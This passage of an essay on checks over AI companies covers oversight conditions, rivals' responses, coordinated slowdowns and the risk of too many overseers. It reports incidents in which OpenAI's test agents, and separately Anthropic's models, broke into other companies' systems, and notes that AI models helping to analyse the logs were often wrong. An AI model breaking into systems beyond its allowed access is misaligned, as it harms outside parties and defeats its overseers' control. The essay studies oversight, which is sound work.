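Reviewers still need expertise. Someone who doesn't understand the subject at all won't catch problems, however unusual their perspective, and a less competent reviewer may also block more good releases. The best reviewer to add knows enough to judge the evidence but has different training, incentives and sources of information. For example, Hugging Face had never tested OpenAI's internal model, but it was monitoring systems that OpenAI wasn't.

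### Six conditions

To stop a bad decision, a checker has to see the evidence, recognise the danger, be willing to object, get the company to act on the objection, and do all this in time. If each step has an 80% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the checker stops about a third of bad decisions. If the company acts on only a tenth of objections and the other four steps each succeed 90% of the time, the checker stops about 6.6%, and perfect access to the company's records would raise that only to about 7.3%.

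These five steps correspond to the first five conditions in the table. The sixth is about what the checker is trying to achieve.

| Condition | What happens without it | A case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The checker never sees the problem | Managers didn't tell Blue Bell's directors about positive listeria tests |
| Competence | The checker sees the evidence but misjudges it | Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold in mathematics by 2025 |
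| Independence | The checker knows but keeps quiet | Auditors in Gujarat passed polluting factories that were paying them |
| Credible sanctions | The company hears the objection and carries on | The chemical industry's association never expelled a member for ignoring its code |
| Timeliness | The objection comes too late | US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash |
| Matching interests | The checker pushes for something that suits itself | The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting military uses of its models |

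An independent checker may not share the interests of the people at risk. The Pentagon didn't depend on Anthropic's approval, and OpenAI's investors in 2023 had the power to act quickly, but neither was mainly trying to protect people from accidents. In terms of the rule, such a checker sets L too low because it would bear little of the harm. A regulator can have the opposite problem. If voters blame it for every accident and give it no credit for useful products, it will set B too low and block too much.

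In the OpenAI incident, different parties met different conditions. OpenAI's staff had access and could stop the tests, but they didn't recognise the danger. Hugging Face had a strong motive to act but no authority over OpenAI. METR and Redwood were independent and competent, but they arrived after the attack, and there were so many logs that they relied on AI models to help study them. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the models' analysis was often wrong or overconfident. California can ask a court to change OpenAI's practices, but it didn't sue until four months after the break-in.

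A regulator could have connected some of them. Kahn argues for one that can investigate such incidents and force companies to hand over evidence. If OpenAI had been required to report the activity its staff saw in late May, or the suspicious traffic on 27 June, a regulator with competent staff might have asked whether the agents could reach other companies, about two weeks before they did. It could also have warned Hugging Face and asked other AI companies to search their records. But a regulator that received thousands of minor alerts might have missed this one, as OpenAI's staff did.

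### What rivals do in response

A check on one company may shift activity to its competitors, which can reduce or reverse the check's benefit. In the first example, the check produced a net gain of 2.2 per release. If competitors replaced half of the releases it stopped, good and bad alike, the gain would fall to 1.1. If less careful competitors caused 80% of the harm it prevented but provided only half of the benefits it blocked, the result would be a net loss of 0.1.

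Competition hardly weakens some checks. If someone had made OpenAI isolate its test systems properly, no rival would have broken into Hugging Face in its place. Competition is a much stronger objection to a check that delays a dangerous ability, such as designing a weapon, because the delay achieves little if another company releases a model with the same ability a month later. Disclosure can even prompt rivals to look for similar problems, as it did when OpenAI's report led Anthropic to find its own break-ins.

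Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. Sam Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported the general direction. But each company can slow only itself, and slowing is expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that over 11 months Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion.

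In his second essay, in November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had raised its standards and wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

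If rivals keep going, such a delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. If it postponed them by only two or three days, Anthropic would have given up a sizeable part of any lead it had and gained the world very little time. But the delay could also have benefits that the number of days gained doesn't measure. Better security could stop thieves from copying the model, and a better-aligned model might not break into anyone's systems.

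Amodei also wants laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his essay's five principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, audits, evaluators with employee-like access, a "speed limit" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier.

### Slowing down together

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law makes this risky. After break-ins by its own models, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, as Kahn reports.

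When competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, the law treats the agreement with suspicion for good reason. The companies can save on research while customers pay the same prices, and they could easily describe the slowdown as a safety measure. Customers might sue, but their interests differ from the wider public's. A subscriber benefits directly from a better chatbot, while most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people.

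Regulators could help by making clear that companies may share reports of break-ins or agree on how to test models. Both are much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to delay products. A law that sets the same pace for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything with each other.

A national law would still not bind foreign rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. China's leaders have made a similar complaint. Kahn reports that before talks with Washington, they wanted evidence that American AI companies faced safety, disclosure and auditing requirements comparable to China's own. This may have been a bargaining position, but if they meant it, stronger checks on American companies could make an international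 agreement easier to reach, because each side could show the other that its own companies faced checks. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1987, when they agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

### Too many overseers

More overseers can also make a company less safe, because each may expect another to catch the problem. Suppose one reviewer working alone would stop 60% of bad releases. Two equally careful reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would together stop 84%. But if each relies on the other and stops only 30%, together they would stop 51%, fewer than one careful reviewer working alone.

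Adding overseers also increases the number of good releases that are wrongly blocked. Three overseers who each independently block 10% of good releases will together block 27%. With the figures from the first example, they would have to stop almost half of the bad releases that would otherwise go ahead for the harm they prevent to equal the benefit they block. The people who lose that benefit may never know it, since nobody can identify the patients a delayed model would have helped.

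OpenAI's staff seem to have had a version of this problem among themselves. One team saw the message board in May, the on-call staff saw it in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand its importance. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff would have needed evidence that the alert was false to let the test continue.

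Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making a named person responsible for every important decision. The company would record who challenged the decision and how the responsible person replied. An outside supervisor would see the full record, while the public would see a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely. If the decision turned out badly, reviewers would judge whether it had been reasonable at the time. Penalising people only for bad outcomes can make them avoid difficult but worthwhile work. For example, a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

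Companies can also satisfy every overseer without changing what they do. An evaluator can approve a checklist without learning whether anyone would stop a dangerous test. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to say who can stop what, how long they have had that power, and whether anyone has used or tested it. They would rather read an admission that a company has never stopped anything than a description of its procedures. But they warn against using the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops could mean either that the overseers are alert or that the engineers are careless. They think the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them is more informative.

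Several people can each have the power to stop a decision while it stays clear who is responsible for what. Before a rocket launch, the controllers for each system report in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Each controller answers for one system and can't assume that someone else is checking it. AI companies and regulators could divide the work similarly, with one overseer responsible for whether the test systems are secure, another for whether the weapons tests were hard enough, and a named executive for the final decision. An objection from either overseer would pause the release for an investigation but wouldn't cancel it.
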